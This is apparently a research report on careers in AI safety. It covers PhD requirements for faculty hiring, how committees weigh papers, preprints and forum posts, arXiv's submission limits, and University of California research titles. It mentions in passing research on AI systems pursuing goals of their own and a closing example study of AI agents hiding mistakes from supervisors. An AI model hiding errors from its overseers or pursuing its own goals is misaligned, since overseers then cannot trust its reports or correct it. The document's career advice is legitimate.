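A department looking for an AI safety professor can hire from among the many people with PhDs in machine learning, computer security, statistics or philosophy who have since moved into the area. Universities relaxed their expectations about the field of the degree when computing was new, and they are doing so again for AI safety, but with so many candidates who have PhDs, they have much less reason to drop the degree itself.

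More recent exceptions tend to be people who were already famous. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, joined Oxford's computer science department in 2016 as a professorial research fellow. His earned degree is a bachelor's in physics. An AI safety researcher with a comparable reputation might well get a similar offer. These exceptions don't much help someone with five good papers, who would be competing for an ordinary assistant professorship.

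There is no well-known case of a university recently hiring someone without a doctorate as a tenure-track AI safety professor. One could exist without attracting attention, since departments are more likely to announce a new professor's research and awards than the lack of a doctorate.

### Do universities reject these applicants, or do few apply?

Universities could have few professors without PhDs because they turn such people away or because hardly any apply, and the rosters don't show which.

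If all 34 AI safety professors had doctorates, that would be good evidence of a barrier only if enough people without doctorates applied. If 1% of applicants had no doctorate and committees treated them like everyone else, there would still be a 71% chance that all 34 professors had one. If 10% of applicants had no doctorate, that chance would drop to about 3%. Nobody publishes the share of applicants without doctorates, so it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth.

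The advertisements are better evidence of a barrier. Most of them rule out anyone who has no doctorate and isn't close to finishing one. The requirement also discourages people from applying, and those people don't appear in the university's figures as rejected applicants.

Other causes would remain even if universities dropped the PhD requirement. Strong researchers without doctorates can often get jobs at AI companies or nonprofits, which may pay more and don't require them to teach. Even people with doctorates often choose those jobs. Of the 22 alumni listed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 14 work outside universities, at organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the evaluation nonprofit METR. Some of them could probably have become professors.

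People outside universities may also lack other things hiring committees want besides a PhD, such as teaching experience, grants and letters from senior academics. If a committee rejects someone who has no PhD and has never taught, it is hard to tell which mattered. The fairest comparison would be between applicants with and without PhDs who have similar papers, references and teaching records, but there may be too few such applicants without PhDs to make it.

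Universities could answer part of the question from records they already have. At some, including UCLA and Miami University, committees mark applicants who fail the basic qualifications. Publishing how many failed only because they had no doctorate would make it much clearer how many people the rule excludes at that stage. Records from the three English searches whose advertisements accept an equivalent to the PhD would be even more useful, because they would show how committees treat applicants without doctorates when they are allowed to consider them.

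The reason for the lack of past examples matters to an applicant mainly when the advertisement is flexible about the PhD. If few people without doctorates apply, the lack of examples shouldn't put off someone with an unusually strong record. An application without a PhD will probably fail if the advertisement clearly requires one.

### Have the AI hiring drives of 2026 changed anything?

There is little sign that departments have loosened the PhD requirement. Those in the Computing Research Association's survey expected to have 1,645 assistant professors a year later, 11.5% more than in 2025, and 1,751 the year after that. These plans cover all of computing, so they don't show how many of the new posts are in AI, let alone AI safety. Plans can also fall through, particularly when so many candidates turn down offers.

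More posts don't necessarily mean looser requirements. The University of York advertised for an AI safety lecturer in 2025 and again in 2026, and the two advertisements used the same wording about the degree. The North American AI posts advertised for 2025–26 still required a finished or nearly finished doctorate.

An earlier hiring boom also left the PhD requirement in place. Wills (2019) surveyed 147 institutions, mostly in the United States, that had looked for tenure-track computer science faculty that year. Only 56% hired at least as many people as they wanted. AI, data mining, machine learning, databases and data science together made up a third of the posts filled, more than those areas' share of new PhDs. If a shortage of specialists were enough to make departments drop the requirement, they would probably have done so then. Some may have made individual exceptions, but the requirement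 was still standard six years later.

Departments have other ways to compete for AI researchers, such as raising salaries, reducing teaching, paying for computing power or letting professors work part-time at a company. These make the job more attractive to people who already meet the requirements. Computing departments are also losing few professors to companies, a loss that might have forced a bigger change. Of 267 faculty departures reported in 2025, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to other academic jobs and only 20 (7.5%) were moves to jobs outside academia.

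People without doctorates may benefit more from growth in teaching jobs. Departments expected the number of teaching professors to rise from 1,064 to 1,152 in a year. In 2025, 15 new teaching professors came from industry and 14 came straight from a PhD. The survey doesn't record how many of the 15 had doctorates, but some departments explicitly accept applicants without one for these jobs.

The 2025 figures don't include professors hired through the 2026 searches, who may not start until the autumn of 2026 or later. The next survey should show whether more assistant professors are coming from industry, but it would also need to record their degrees to show whether universities have become more willing to hire people without PhDs.

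## How do hiring committees weigh conference papers, arXiv preprints and forum posts?

Once applicants meet the degree requirement, published research matters most, and in computing that mainly means papers at selective conferences. A preprint can help if other researchers cite it or a referee vouches for it. Forum posts probably count for little until their author turns them into a paper. Professional guidance in North America is fairly clear about conferences and preprints but doesn't mention forums. Evidence of what committees actually do is much scarcer, and most of it comes from biology.

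### What the Computing Research Association advises

Computing researchers have had to defend their conferences to other disciplines. A dean who trained in chemistry or history may expect journal articles and think a list of conference papers looks weak. In 1999 David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman set out the field's reply in the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They wrote that a conference paper took about seven months to appear, while a journal article took one to two years. Conference papers usually had four or five reviewers, compared with two or three for journal articles. The main disadvantages of conference papers were tight page limits and little time to polish the writing.

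The 1999 memo also covered software, chips and other things that researchers build. Anyone can make something new in computing, so researchers have to show that their creation is better than what came before and that one of their ideas made it better. Patterson and his co-authors thought letters from people who knew the work were the most direct evidence of this. They also warned that a popular program may contain no new ideas.

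By 2015 the Computing Research Association was more worried about researchers publishing too much. One of its committees interviewed the heads of more than 75 computing units in universities and industry. According to the summary in the association's *CRA Best Practices Memo on Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion*, the committee recommended judging job applicants on their best one or two publications, along with the research statement, letters and other usual material, and tenure candidates on their best three to five. Under this advice, having more papers doesn't automatically give an applicant an advantage.

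The association updated its advice twice in 2025. In July, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) described conference papers as "on par with or preferred to journals" and noted that the best-regarded conferences may accept fewer than 20% of submissions. It also listed other ways to share important research, including open-source software, datasets, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and "early dissemination". The paper doesn't define this last term, which presumably covers preprints and could also include forum posts.

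In the longer September guidance on judging this other work, Amato and colleagues suggest, for example, looking at how many people download or use a piece of software, but they want experts to decide whether the software makes an intellectual contribution. This could help AI safety researchers with an engineering background. Someone who built a benchmark that several AI companies use has evidence of influence even if the accompanying paper is short, though they still need to explain what the benchmark measures that earlier ones didn't.

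Hiring committees are more cautious about preprints, since they can pad a thin record. Amato and colleagues also ask authors to link a preprint to its reviewed version so that readers can find the final version, which may have fewer citations.

Committees should also allow for differences between subfields, according to the July document. In some, a whole PhD produces two or three papers, while in others a student may publish several a year. AI safety includes both kinds of work, so a theorist with two papers may have been as productive as someone with eight papers testing language models. A committee with no safety researcher might not know that, but applicants can explain it in a sentence of the research statement or ask a referee to.

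Departments are free to ignore all of this advice. The association has recommended quality over quantity for at least a decade, yet in 2025 Amato and colleagues wrote that counting publications had become more common. They suggest one cause is that nobody has time to read everything a prolific researcher has written. The advice is therefore better evidence of what senior computer scientists think committees should do than of what committees do.

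### What committees do in practice

*A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* (Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed survey of applicants. It covers 317 people who applied for faculty jobs in 2018–19, 85% of them in the life sciences and most working in the United States. They sent 7,644 applications and received 359 offers.

Of the 270 people who answered the question, 55% had posted at least one preprint, and 40% had one that no journal had yet published when they applied. Several said preprints had helped them show they were productive. The survey didn't measure whether those applicants would have done worse without them.

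Applicants with more total citations tended to get offers from a larger share of their applications, but there was no significant link with the number of papers or first-author papers. The median applicant with a first-author paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science* got offers from 11% of applications, compared with 2% for the median applicant without one, though most people who got offers had no such paper. A statistical model using the applicants' records correctly classified who had received an offer only about 70% of the time, so a good deal depended on things the survey didn't measure, such as letters and research proposals.

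Fernandes and colleagues also asked 15 search committee members about preprints, 14 of them in the life sciences and one in engineering. Two-thirds viewed preprints favorably, though generally as weaker evidence than published papers. The sample is too small to give a precise figure, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts, but the answers suggest that committees in these fields probably don't dismiss preprints altogether.

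A larger survey is less encouraging. In 2022, Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues questioned 485 biologists who had recently served on hiring, promotion or grant committees (*A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, 2026). Of these, 81% considered peer-reviewed publications very or extremely important. Only 40% thought it that important to judge whether an applicant's preprints were credible, and 41% thought so for computer code. Some of the others may have trusted preprints without checking, but it seems more likely that they gave them little weight.

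The survey may even overstate how much committees value preprints. Hrynaszkiewicz and his co-authors work for PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, and 77% of responses came through its mailing lists. People who choose such journals may be more open to preprints than other biologists. Almost a quarter of the respondents had served only on grant committees, which judge the proposed project as well as the applicant.

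Hiring in biology is an imperfect guide to hiring in AI. Machine learning researchers have routinely read new work on arXiv for much longer than biologists have used preprints, so an AI committee is unlikely to find a preprint strange. But AI conferences usually review papers within months, while biology journals can take a year or more, so a biologist's year-old preprint may still be under review. If an AI researcher's preprint is three years old and no conference has published it, the committee may wonder how many have rejected it.

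The best evidence from computing is older and doesn't separate preprints from other papers. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) modeled which applicants North American departments hired, using data on where professors had trained and worked, and found that publication records were an important factor in evaluating candidates. There seems to be no survey of AI search committees like the ones in biology, and few members of AI search committees have publicly described how they treated unreviewed papers.

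Written rules sometimes mention preprints. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* gives examples from the life sciences, up to 2020, of universities that accept them in promotion cases or invite applicants to include them. British departments must also consider the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that grades universities' research and affects their funding. *Preprints and Scholarly Communication* reports that the framework's 2019 guidance allowed universities to submit preprints but preferred final versions. A department hiring a lecturer therefore had some reason to prefer a candidate whose papers had already passed review.

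In *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers*, respondents had no strong opinion on whether preprints improve the chances of being hired, promoted or given tenure.

### How an unreviewed paper can still help

Citations are the easiest form of support for a committee to check. They show that other researchers have noticed a paper, but not necessarily that they believe it. Fifty citations from groups that used a method in their own experiments mean more than two hundred from papers that only mention it in a list. Applicants can show that others have used their work by naming one or two groups that built on it.

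A reference letter can partly substitute for peer review. A referee can explain that they reproduced the main result, found a mistake that the applicant then fixed, or used the method to test a model before releasing it. A conference acceptance shows only that a few anonymous reviewers and a program committee were satisfied. The letter may be more informative, but hiring committees know that referees usually favor the applicant.

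Applicants could also use public reviews of their preprints. *Recommendations for accelerating open preprint peer review* advises authors to ask for such reviews, and departments to consider them in hiring and say so on their websites. An applicant could link to a detailed review by a known researcher, including the criticisms, and show how they addressed them. This is more useful than a preprint alone if someone on the committee reads it.

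At the job talk, professors can question the applicant about the research directly. Applicants often include new results that no conference has reviewed yet, and a clear answer to a hard question can settle doubts about those results. The talk can also hurt an applicant's chances. In a survey by Fernandes and colleagues, 10 of 15 committee members thought candidates often underperformed at interview.

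But most applicants never get that far. Two-thirds of those committee members said that a search typically drew more than 200 applicants, and committees usually invited between five and eight to visit. A member who spent ten minutes on each of 200 applications would need 33 hours, and ten minutes isn't enough to read the papers properly. This helps explain why the name of a respected conference carries so much weight in the first round. Many departments read the letters only after that round, so an applicant with unreviewed work is weakest when the committee is rejecting the most people.

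In the biology survey, 57% of respondents used the journal's reputation, or a measure of how often its articles are cited, to judge whether research was credible. Only 56% were very satisfied with their ability to assess an applicant's research with the resources they had. They probably know that a journal's name is a rough guide to any one paper, but use it because it's quick.

### arXiv's submission limit and the flood of papers

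On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Kat Boboris, 2026) calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Recent submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets in one month.

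Growth has been even faster in AI. Submissions to arXiv's main AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit. arXiv has complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers, the news site 404 Media reported (Gault, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small share of authors for much of the problem.

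The limit shouldn't hinder most job applicants. It allows two papers a month, or 24 a year, while applicants in the life-sciences survey had a median of 13 publications in their whole careers. It may be awkward for someone who saves several papers for the weeks before application deadlines, especially because, as Avasthi points out, rejected submissions count too. The rule applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do.

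arXiv's author cap has not stopped submissions from rising so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That was about 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy.

For hiring, the more important change is that a committee can learn less from the fact that someone has posted a preprint. Suppose an arXiv category used to receive 1,000 papers a month, and half were solid. If submissions rise to 6,000 and the number of solid papers doubles to 1,000, the share of solid ones falls from a half to a sixth. A reader who knows only that a paper is on arXiv then has much less reason to trust it.

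This mostly hurts applicants without a university affiliation or a famous co-author, because committees already have other reasons to take applicants from well-known groups seriously. Citation counts may also become less informative, since every extra paper cites dozens of others and some authors let AI tools choose the references.

Posting to arXiv has also become harder for newcomers. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes there, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who plainly hadn't checked AI-generated text, and such a ban would be hard to explain to a search committee. Evidence could include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, according to 404 Media.

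In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, unless they have passed peer review elsewhere. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are unaffected, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The rule matters particularly to AI safety because a lot of early thinking about alignment takes the form of arguments about what future systems might do. Someone who writes that kind of paper may now need to get it through peer review before posting it on arXiv. One option is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which has had a separate track for position papers since 2024.

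### What forum writing counts for

Much of this informal research appears on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for technical work on alignment. Readers comment on posts and vote them up or down, but posts don't have to pass peer review before they are published.

The Alignment Forum's founders thought that a conference or journal might have been the right investment twenty years earlier, but that an online forum could now provide faster and more thorough review. Sometimes it does, since a popular post can get detailed criticism from several leading researchers within a day, faster than at any conference.

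The organizers of *An Alignment Journal*, a planned peer-reviewed journal, describe feedback on forum posts as very uneven and often lacking deep expert review except for the most popular work. They also call it "illegible", meaning roughly that an outsider can't easily tell how good the checking was. A professor of computer vision who sees a post with 150 votes and 40 comments can't tell whether the commenters were experts who looked for flaws in the argument or friends of the author.

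Hiring guidance in computing doesn't help that professor, because neither of the association's 2025 documents mentions forum posts or blogs. Some other disciplines have gone further. The American Anthropological Association (2017), for example, has published guidelines to help tenure committees judge scholarship aimed at the public. Those guidelines concern people who already have academic posts, and public scholarship is somewhat different from technical research on a forum, but they suggest that a field can write rules for this kind of work.

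Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI systems, is one academic who also writes for the public. He will become an assistant professor at Berkeley's School of Information in autumn 2027. His web page has a section for *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter he writes with the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan. The page also lists papers in *Science*, at ICML and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, as well as best-paper and impact awards from other conferences.

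Kapoor's writing may have helped him get hired at Berkeley. He and Narayanan also wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which *Nature* named one of the ten best books of 2024. A school of information might value a large public readership more than a theoretical computer science group would. But he is finishing a PhD at Princeton and has the peer-reviewed papers that a committee would expect, so his appointment is very weak evidence about the chances of someone who has only a newsletter.

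### Turning a post into a paper

The surest way to get academic credit for a forum post is to turn it into a paper. In April 2024, Andy Arditi and several colleagues posted early results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum showing that a single direction in a chatbot's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused harmful requests. Their full paper appeared that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. On a CV, the conference paper earns the academic credit, and the post shows when the idea first became public.

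Researchers who rewrite a forum post as a paper usually have to explain how their result differs from earlier research, including papers that forum readers may not know. They may also need to repeat an experiment on more models or compare a method with simpler alternatives. Reviewers can then ask for further tests, and some ideas will fail them.

The paper will usually be shorter too. A reader of *An Alignment Journal* pointed to one body of exploratory work that probably couldn't go in a journal as it stood, but might make a good paper at a fifth of the length. The cut material, such as failed approaches and half-formed questions, may still be valuable to other researchers, which is a reason to leave the original post online and link to it.

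Machine learning conferences generally let authors post their work publicly before submitting it, but the rules vary and can change from year to year. Some conferences restrict how authors publicize work under review, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote it. It's worth checking the rules before posting a thread about a submitted paper.

### Journals and conferences for alignment research

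AI safety researchers can get peer review at the large machine learning conferences, which publish many papers on testing models, making them more robust and understanding their internal workings. AAAI, a large general AI conference, also had a special track on AI alignment in 2025. A computing department can easily recognize papers like these.

More theoretical or speculative research has fewer obvious venues. *An Alignment Journal* describes a planned journal for foundational alignment research that existing venues serve badly. Its organizers want to review papers quickly, pay reviewers and credit them by name, and automate parts of the process. Reviewers would also summarize each paper's contribution, which a hiring committee member from another area might find more useful than the acceptance itself.

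A new journal has no reputation, though, and hurried readers look for one. An early paper there would probably help most with committees that include someone who knows the editors. An established conference is the safer choice for an author's best work, if the paper fits. The journal makes more sense for a paper that conferences would reject as too speculative or too long.

Workshops are less formal meetings, often attached to a conference, and many accept short papers after light review. They are good places to meet future referees and get comments, but the journal's organizers argue that they filter poorly for quality and don't provide formal publications that help a career. A workshop paper is a reasonable first publication for someone new to research, but four of them don't substitute for one good conference paper.

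### Should committees count forum posts?

There is a good argument for hiring committees to read preprints and forum posts, because some influential ideas in AI safety appeared on forums before they reached academic journals or conferences. In 2019, for instance, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, one of the better-known works in the field, as both a series of forum posts and a preprint. It examined how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own, and many later academic papers cite it.

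Forum posts can also show how an author responds to criticism and whether they admit mistakes, which is hard to see in a paper. Posts often have a single author, so the applicant's contribution is clearer than in a paper with twelve names.

The arguments against giving forum posts much weight are stronger, at least for professorships. Votes on a post measure its popularity within one community, which has its own interests and assumptions. Researchers who know prominent members of that community may get more attention than equally good researchers who don't. A committee would also struggle to treat applicants fairly if it counted posts on a site that some committee members read every day and others had never visited.

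Reading time is also a problem. One applicant might list twenty posts that each take 15 minutes to read, which adds up to five hours, not counting the papers.

A sensible compromise is for committees to treat a forum post like any other unreviewed document, reading it if the applicant submits it as one of their best pieces of work and ignoring it otherwise. This fits the association's 2015 advice to concentrate on the best one or two publications. Applicants can help by listing two or three posts under a separate heading, with a line on what each led to, such as a paper, a tool or a change in how a company tests its models. Mixing posts with reviewed papers can look like padding.

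### Two applicants in the same search

Suppose an American computing department is hiring an assistant professor in AI and requires a finished or nearly finished PhD. Two of its 200 applicants work on AI safety and will finish their doctorates in the spring.

Ruth has four first-author papers at NeurIPS and ICML, with 90 citations between them. Owen has three preprints with 600 citations, a benchmark that two AI companies use, and twenty forum posts. He never sent the preprints to a conference because he wanted to move on to the next project.

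Ruth and Owen both meet the basic qualifications. Two of the committee's five members read each application, so each member reads 80, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. Both of Ruth's readers recognize the conferences immediately and give her 4 out of 5 for research. One of Owen's readers works on language models, knows the benchmark and gives him a 5. The other studies computer networks, sees no reviewed papers and gives him a 2.

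Ruth's average is 4 and Owen's is 3.5. If the longlist cutoff is 3.7, Owen is out unless his first reader argues for him at the meeting. Two readers from outside AI would have given Ruth about the same score, but they might have given Owen an average of 2, and nobody would have discussed him.

Suppose the first reader does speak up, and both applicants reach the longlist. The committee now has time to read a paper or two by each, and it asks for letters. Ruth's letters are good, but they mostly repeat what her papers show. One of Owen's comes from a researcher at an AI company, who describes a dangerous behavior that the benchmark caught before a model's release. His adviser explains why the preprints never went to a conference. The committee may prefer Owen, because it now has better evidence that his research changed what other people do.

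Both are invited to give a job talk. Someone asks Owen why he has avoided peer review. If he says that reviewers don't understand alignment, he will probably lose votes, because he is asking the department to let him train students who need to publish. He would do better to say that he has submitted his strongest preprint, describe the most serious criticism it has received and show the experiment he ran in response. Ruth's four papers are on four separate topics, so she has to persuade the faculty that they form a research program.

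His forum posts have come up only once so far. A professor read one the night before the interview and enjoyed it, which made for a better conversation over lunch.

If the faculty vote for Owen, the department chair has to justify the choice to a dean who may never have heard of the benchmark. The chair can do that with the letters and citations, but it takes more explaining than Ruth's list of conferences would have. If Owen had submitted one preprint to NeurIPS a year earlier and it had been accepted, he could have avoided much of the trouble, both here and in the first round.

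If neither Ruth nor Owen had a PhD or was studying for one, the department would reject both at the first check, without reading their papers. At a university like York, which accepts "equivalent experience", they would both have a chance. Ruth could probably make her case more easily, because a PhD thesis in machine learning often consists of three or four papers much like hers.

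## Which university research-scientist titles can be held without a PhD?

The University of California lets people without a PhD hold the title of Specialist, even at its highest rank, if they have enough experience. Its other two research titles normally require a doctorate. Georgia Tech accepts a master's degree plus experience for its Senior Research Scientist title. But people in jobs like these often can't apply for grants in their own name, which limits what they can do more than the title does.

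The Taulbee Survey showed that computing departments have few research posts. The University of California is a useful case because it publishes its rules and employs about 4,900 researchers across all subjects, according to its *RA — Academic Researchers*. The union UAW 4811 represents them under a contract that runs until September 30, 2027.

### The University of California's three research titles

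The university's campuses share a personnel manual, and each campus adds its own rules. The manual divides most non-faculty researchers into three series, each a ladder of ranks.

Professional Researchers at the University of California do independent research at the level of a professor, without teaching duties. Under the university's *Professional Research Series* (2003), reviewers apply the standards for professors to their research just as rigorously. Berkeley and San Diego call them research scientists, so an advertisement there for an "Assistant Research Scientist" is for the lowest Professional Researcher rank.

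Project Scientists make original contributions to a project but don't have to lead it. Under the University of California's *Project (e.g., Scientist) Series* (2003), a professor or Professional Researcher normally supervises them.

Specialists provide a particular skill. UC Davis' *Academic Federation Research Titles Comparison Chart* (2013) gives laboratory instruments and data management as examples. In AI safety, a Specialist might build tests for language models or run experiments that a professor has designed.

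The table combines the manual with the University of California's *Article 26 Specialist Series* (2025), the part of the union contract that covers Specialists.

| | Professional Researcher | Project Scientist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Leads research | Contributes original research to a team | Provides specialized skills |
| Degree | Doctorate or equivalent | Doctorate or equivalent | Degree or experience, depending on rank |
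| Who can make an exception | Chancellor | Chancellor | Not needed, because experience can count |
| Length of appointment in the manual or contract | Up to two years, or three at full rank | Up to two years, or three at full rank | Normally at least one year, then two or three after the first merit review |
| Limit on years at a junior rank | Eight as Assistant | Eight as Assistant, on some campuses | Three as Junior |

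None of the three leads to tenure or to membership of the Academic Senate, the body through which professors help to govern the university.

### What a Specialist needs at each rank

The University of California's systemwide policy on Specialists, *Specialist Series* (APM 330, 2018), accepts experience as an alternative to a degree at every rank and calls its qualifications "general guidelines". Even a full Specialist needs only "a terminal degree (or equivalent degree) or ten or more years of experience". For the Junior rank, the policy lists experience with software programs as one example of what can replace a bachelor's degree.

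The union contract keeps most of these guidelines but changes those for Assistant Specialists. The manual's guideline is a master's degree or five years of experience. The contract's is four to six years of training or experience, and it lists a master's degree, or a bachelor's plus three years of research, as suitable examples.

A campus can be stricter. UC Santa Cruz's *Specialist Series* (2022) says that Specialists at every rank "must possess" at least a bachelor's degree.

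| Rank | Union contract | Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Bachelor's, or equivalent research experience | Bachelor's |
| Assistant | Four to six years of training or experience | Master's, or bachelor's plus two years |
| Associate | Master's, or five to ten years of experience | Master's, or bachelor's plus six years |
| Full | Terminal degree, or at least ten years of experience | Terminal degree, or bachelor's plus ten years |

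Suppose someone left college after a year and has spent the past twelve years building machine learning systems. Under the systemwide guidelines, a campus could consider them for the highest Specialist rank, but Santa Cruz's written policy would bar them from even the Junior Specialist rank. To appoint someone with a bachelor's degree as an Assistant Specialist, Santa Cruz asks for two years of experience, while the systemwide guidelines ask for three.

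These differences may not last. Santa Cruz marked its policy as awaiting revision after the university and the union ratified a new contract in December 2022. UC Santa Barbara's *Specialist Series*, revised in April 2026, follows the contract closely. The UC Davis chart was much stricter, requiring a PhD and at least five years of experience for a full Specialist, but it dates from 2013 and may no longer apply. It would help anyone considering a Specialist job to check the campus's current rules as well as the systemwide ones.

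The senior ranks require more than years of experience. The University of California normally expects an Associate Specialist to have contributed to published research and done some university or public service. Full Specialists should also have professional recognition in their field. An engineer who has spent ten years on confidential work at an AI company may find these expectations harder to meet than someone with less experience and several public papers.

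However, specialists don't have to be the main author of those papers. When the university considers a raise or promotion, it accepts patents, presentations, papers that thank the person in the acknowledgments, and letters from collaborators explaining what the person contributed. This suits people who built the software behind a result but didn't write much of the paper. Most committees define research output much more narrowly for assistant professors.

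### How long the job lasts

At the University of California, a Specialist's first appointment must last at least a year, provided there is enough work and money. Any reappointment before the first merit review must also last at least a year. After that review, any reappointment must last at least as long as the normal gap between reviews, which is two years for Assistant and Associate Specialists and usually three for full Specialists. Specialists who stay therefore get somewhat more security than they would expect from the one-year term in a typical advertisement.

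The university can still decline to reappoint a Specialist. If the Specialist has served for less than eight consecutive years, the appointment ends on the date in the contract unless the university renews it. After eight years of at least half-time work on the same campus, a Specialist is entitled to sixty days' notice, a reason, and a chance to respond. Lack of money is an acceptable reason. The university can also lay a Specialist off before the end date if funding runs out.

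Each rank has several steps. Someone who starts at the bottom and moves at the normal pace spends two years as a Junior Specialist, six as an Assistant and eight as an Associate, so it takes 16 years to become a full Specialist. A department can hire an experienced outsider directly into a higher rank, so it is worth negotiating rank before accepting an offer. Specialists can also ask for an early review, though the university can refuse. Campuses that divide each step in half, such as UC Davis, don't offer this option.

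Junior Specialists can hold the title for at most three years, but UC Santa Barbara confirms that the other Specialist ranks have no such limit. An Assistant Specialist without a PhD can stay at that rank as long as they have funding and good enough reviews, while an Assistant Research Scientist with a PhD normally must be promoted or leave within eight years.

### Three AI safety jobs at Berkeley

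Job boards reposted advertisements for two quite different jobs at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered $124,200 to $156,000 to lead research on AI safety. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025) offered $63,500 to $70,700 to help research a book about the risk that AI causes human extinction. Both jobs were full-time and lasted a year, but could be extended depending on performance and funding.

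Applicants for the research scientist job needed a PhD or an equivalent foreign degree when they applied. The person hired would set research directions, lead several projects, write peer-reviewed papers and mentor PhD students. The topics included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and methods for interpreting what a system has learned. The center preferred applicants with experience leading full-time research and a strong publication record at leading conferences and journals.

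The center required only a bachelor's degree for the Specialist job. The specialist would review scientific literature, find historical sources, look into current events, check facts and collect comments on the manuscript. They would also use AI research tools and check the tools' output. The center preferred applicants who could understand technical computer science and had some experience in science communication. Familiarity with writing on AI alignment was desirable but not essential.

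This second job could still help someone who wants to work in AI safety, because they would learn the field's arguments in detail and work with people who could later write them a reference. But they wouldn't run experiments, and the advertisement doesn't promise authorship. Someone hoping to become a technical researcher should ask for time to work on a paper, or look for a Specialist job that involves experiments.

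The center's advertisement required only a bachelor's degree, while the union contract suggests that an Assistant Specialist with a bachelor's should also have three years of research experience. A new graduate could therefore meet the center's requirement but struggle to justify the rank. The requirement was also stricter than the contract in one respect, because it excluded someone with ten years of experience and no degree, even though the systemwide guidelines might have allowed their appointment.

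A third job falls between these two in pay and independence. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025) offered $97,000 to $121,800 for a year's research at the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence on AI safety in systems of several interacting agents. The scientist would join a team, review existing research, identify new risks, and help design and test ways to reduce them. The center required a PhD, although a strong engineer without one might be able to do much of that work.

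The research scientist earns $60,700 a year more than the Specialist at the bottom of their pay ranges and $85,300 more at the top. Berkeley can pay Specialists above the published scale when it needs to compete for them, so an experienced programmer could ask about this. The two jobs involve very different work, and the research scientist needs much more experience, so the pay gap doesn't show how much a PhD alone is worth.

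### Visa limits

Applicants from abroad may need an H-1B, a common US work visa for jobs that require specialized knowledge. UC Berkeley won't sponsor a new H-1B petition for its Assistant Research Scientist job if the petition goes through a US consulate and requires a $100,000 supplemental fee. The advertisement allows exceptions only where the job description clearly offers one, and this description doesn't.

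The restriction doesn't exclude all foreign applicants. Someone who already has permission to work in the United States wouldn't need the petition, and an applicant who qualifies for another type of visa might not either. A researcher abroad with neither would probably have to persuade Berkeley to change its position, and should ask about this before spending a week on the application.

Neither the Specialist nor the Project Scientist advertisement contains this sentence. Berkeley opened the Specialist search on September 4, 2025, about two weeks before President Trump announced the fee, and the Project Scientist search only three weeks after the announcement, so the sentence's absence is weak evidence that Berkeley would have paid the fee.

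### Why principal investigator status matters more than the title

At UC Santa Cruz, the principal investigator (PI) designs and manages the project, reports to the funder, certifies the project's spending and is responsible for its scientific integrity. Someone who can't be a PI can still come up with the idea and do most of the research, but another person has final authority over the project and its money.

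At the University of California, Professional Researchers who work at least half-time can generally submit research proposals, as professors can. Project Scientists and Specialists usually need an exception to do so. The details differ by campus.

| Title | PI status at San Diego | PI status at Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Professional Researcher | Automatic | Automatic if salaried at half-time or more |
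| Project Scientist | Automatic as co-PI with a professor or research scientist; exception needed to lead alone | Exception needed |
| Specialist | Exception needed, possibly only as co-PI | Not eligible |
| Postdoc | Automatic for fellowships; exception needed for other grants | Exception needed, and rarely granted |

UC San Diego's rules for Specialists are slightly inconsistent. *Specialist Series* (2020) bars them from being PIs. They may be co-PIs, who share responsibility for the grant, but only by exception and alongside a professor or research scientist. *Eligibility to Submit Proposals for Extramural Support* (2025), which covers every job title, also requires Specialists to get an exception but doesn't limit them to co-PI. A Specialist might be able to argue that the newer rule applies, but shouldn't take a job on that assumption.

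The systemwide guidance has also become more cautious about letting Specialists be PIs. The University of California's *Specialist Series Toolkit* (2012, reissued in 2015) described Specialists as eligible to be PIs, which distinguished them from staff research associates. Under the current union contract, they may only be considered for exceptional PI or co-PI status under local rules.

A PhD doesn't guarantee PI status either. Stanford University's *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions* restricts the role to members of its Academic Council and its medical faculty, with specific exceptions. A research scientist there could have a doctorate and an excellent publication record and still need a professor to apply for the grant. Someone choosing between universities should compare the PI rules for each exact job title as well as its degree requirements.

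### Applying for a grant as a Specialist

Suppose a Specialist at San Diego wants to study whether AI agents hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. A foundation might pay $200,000, enough to cover a year of the Specialist's salary, some computing and part of a PhD student's time.

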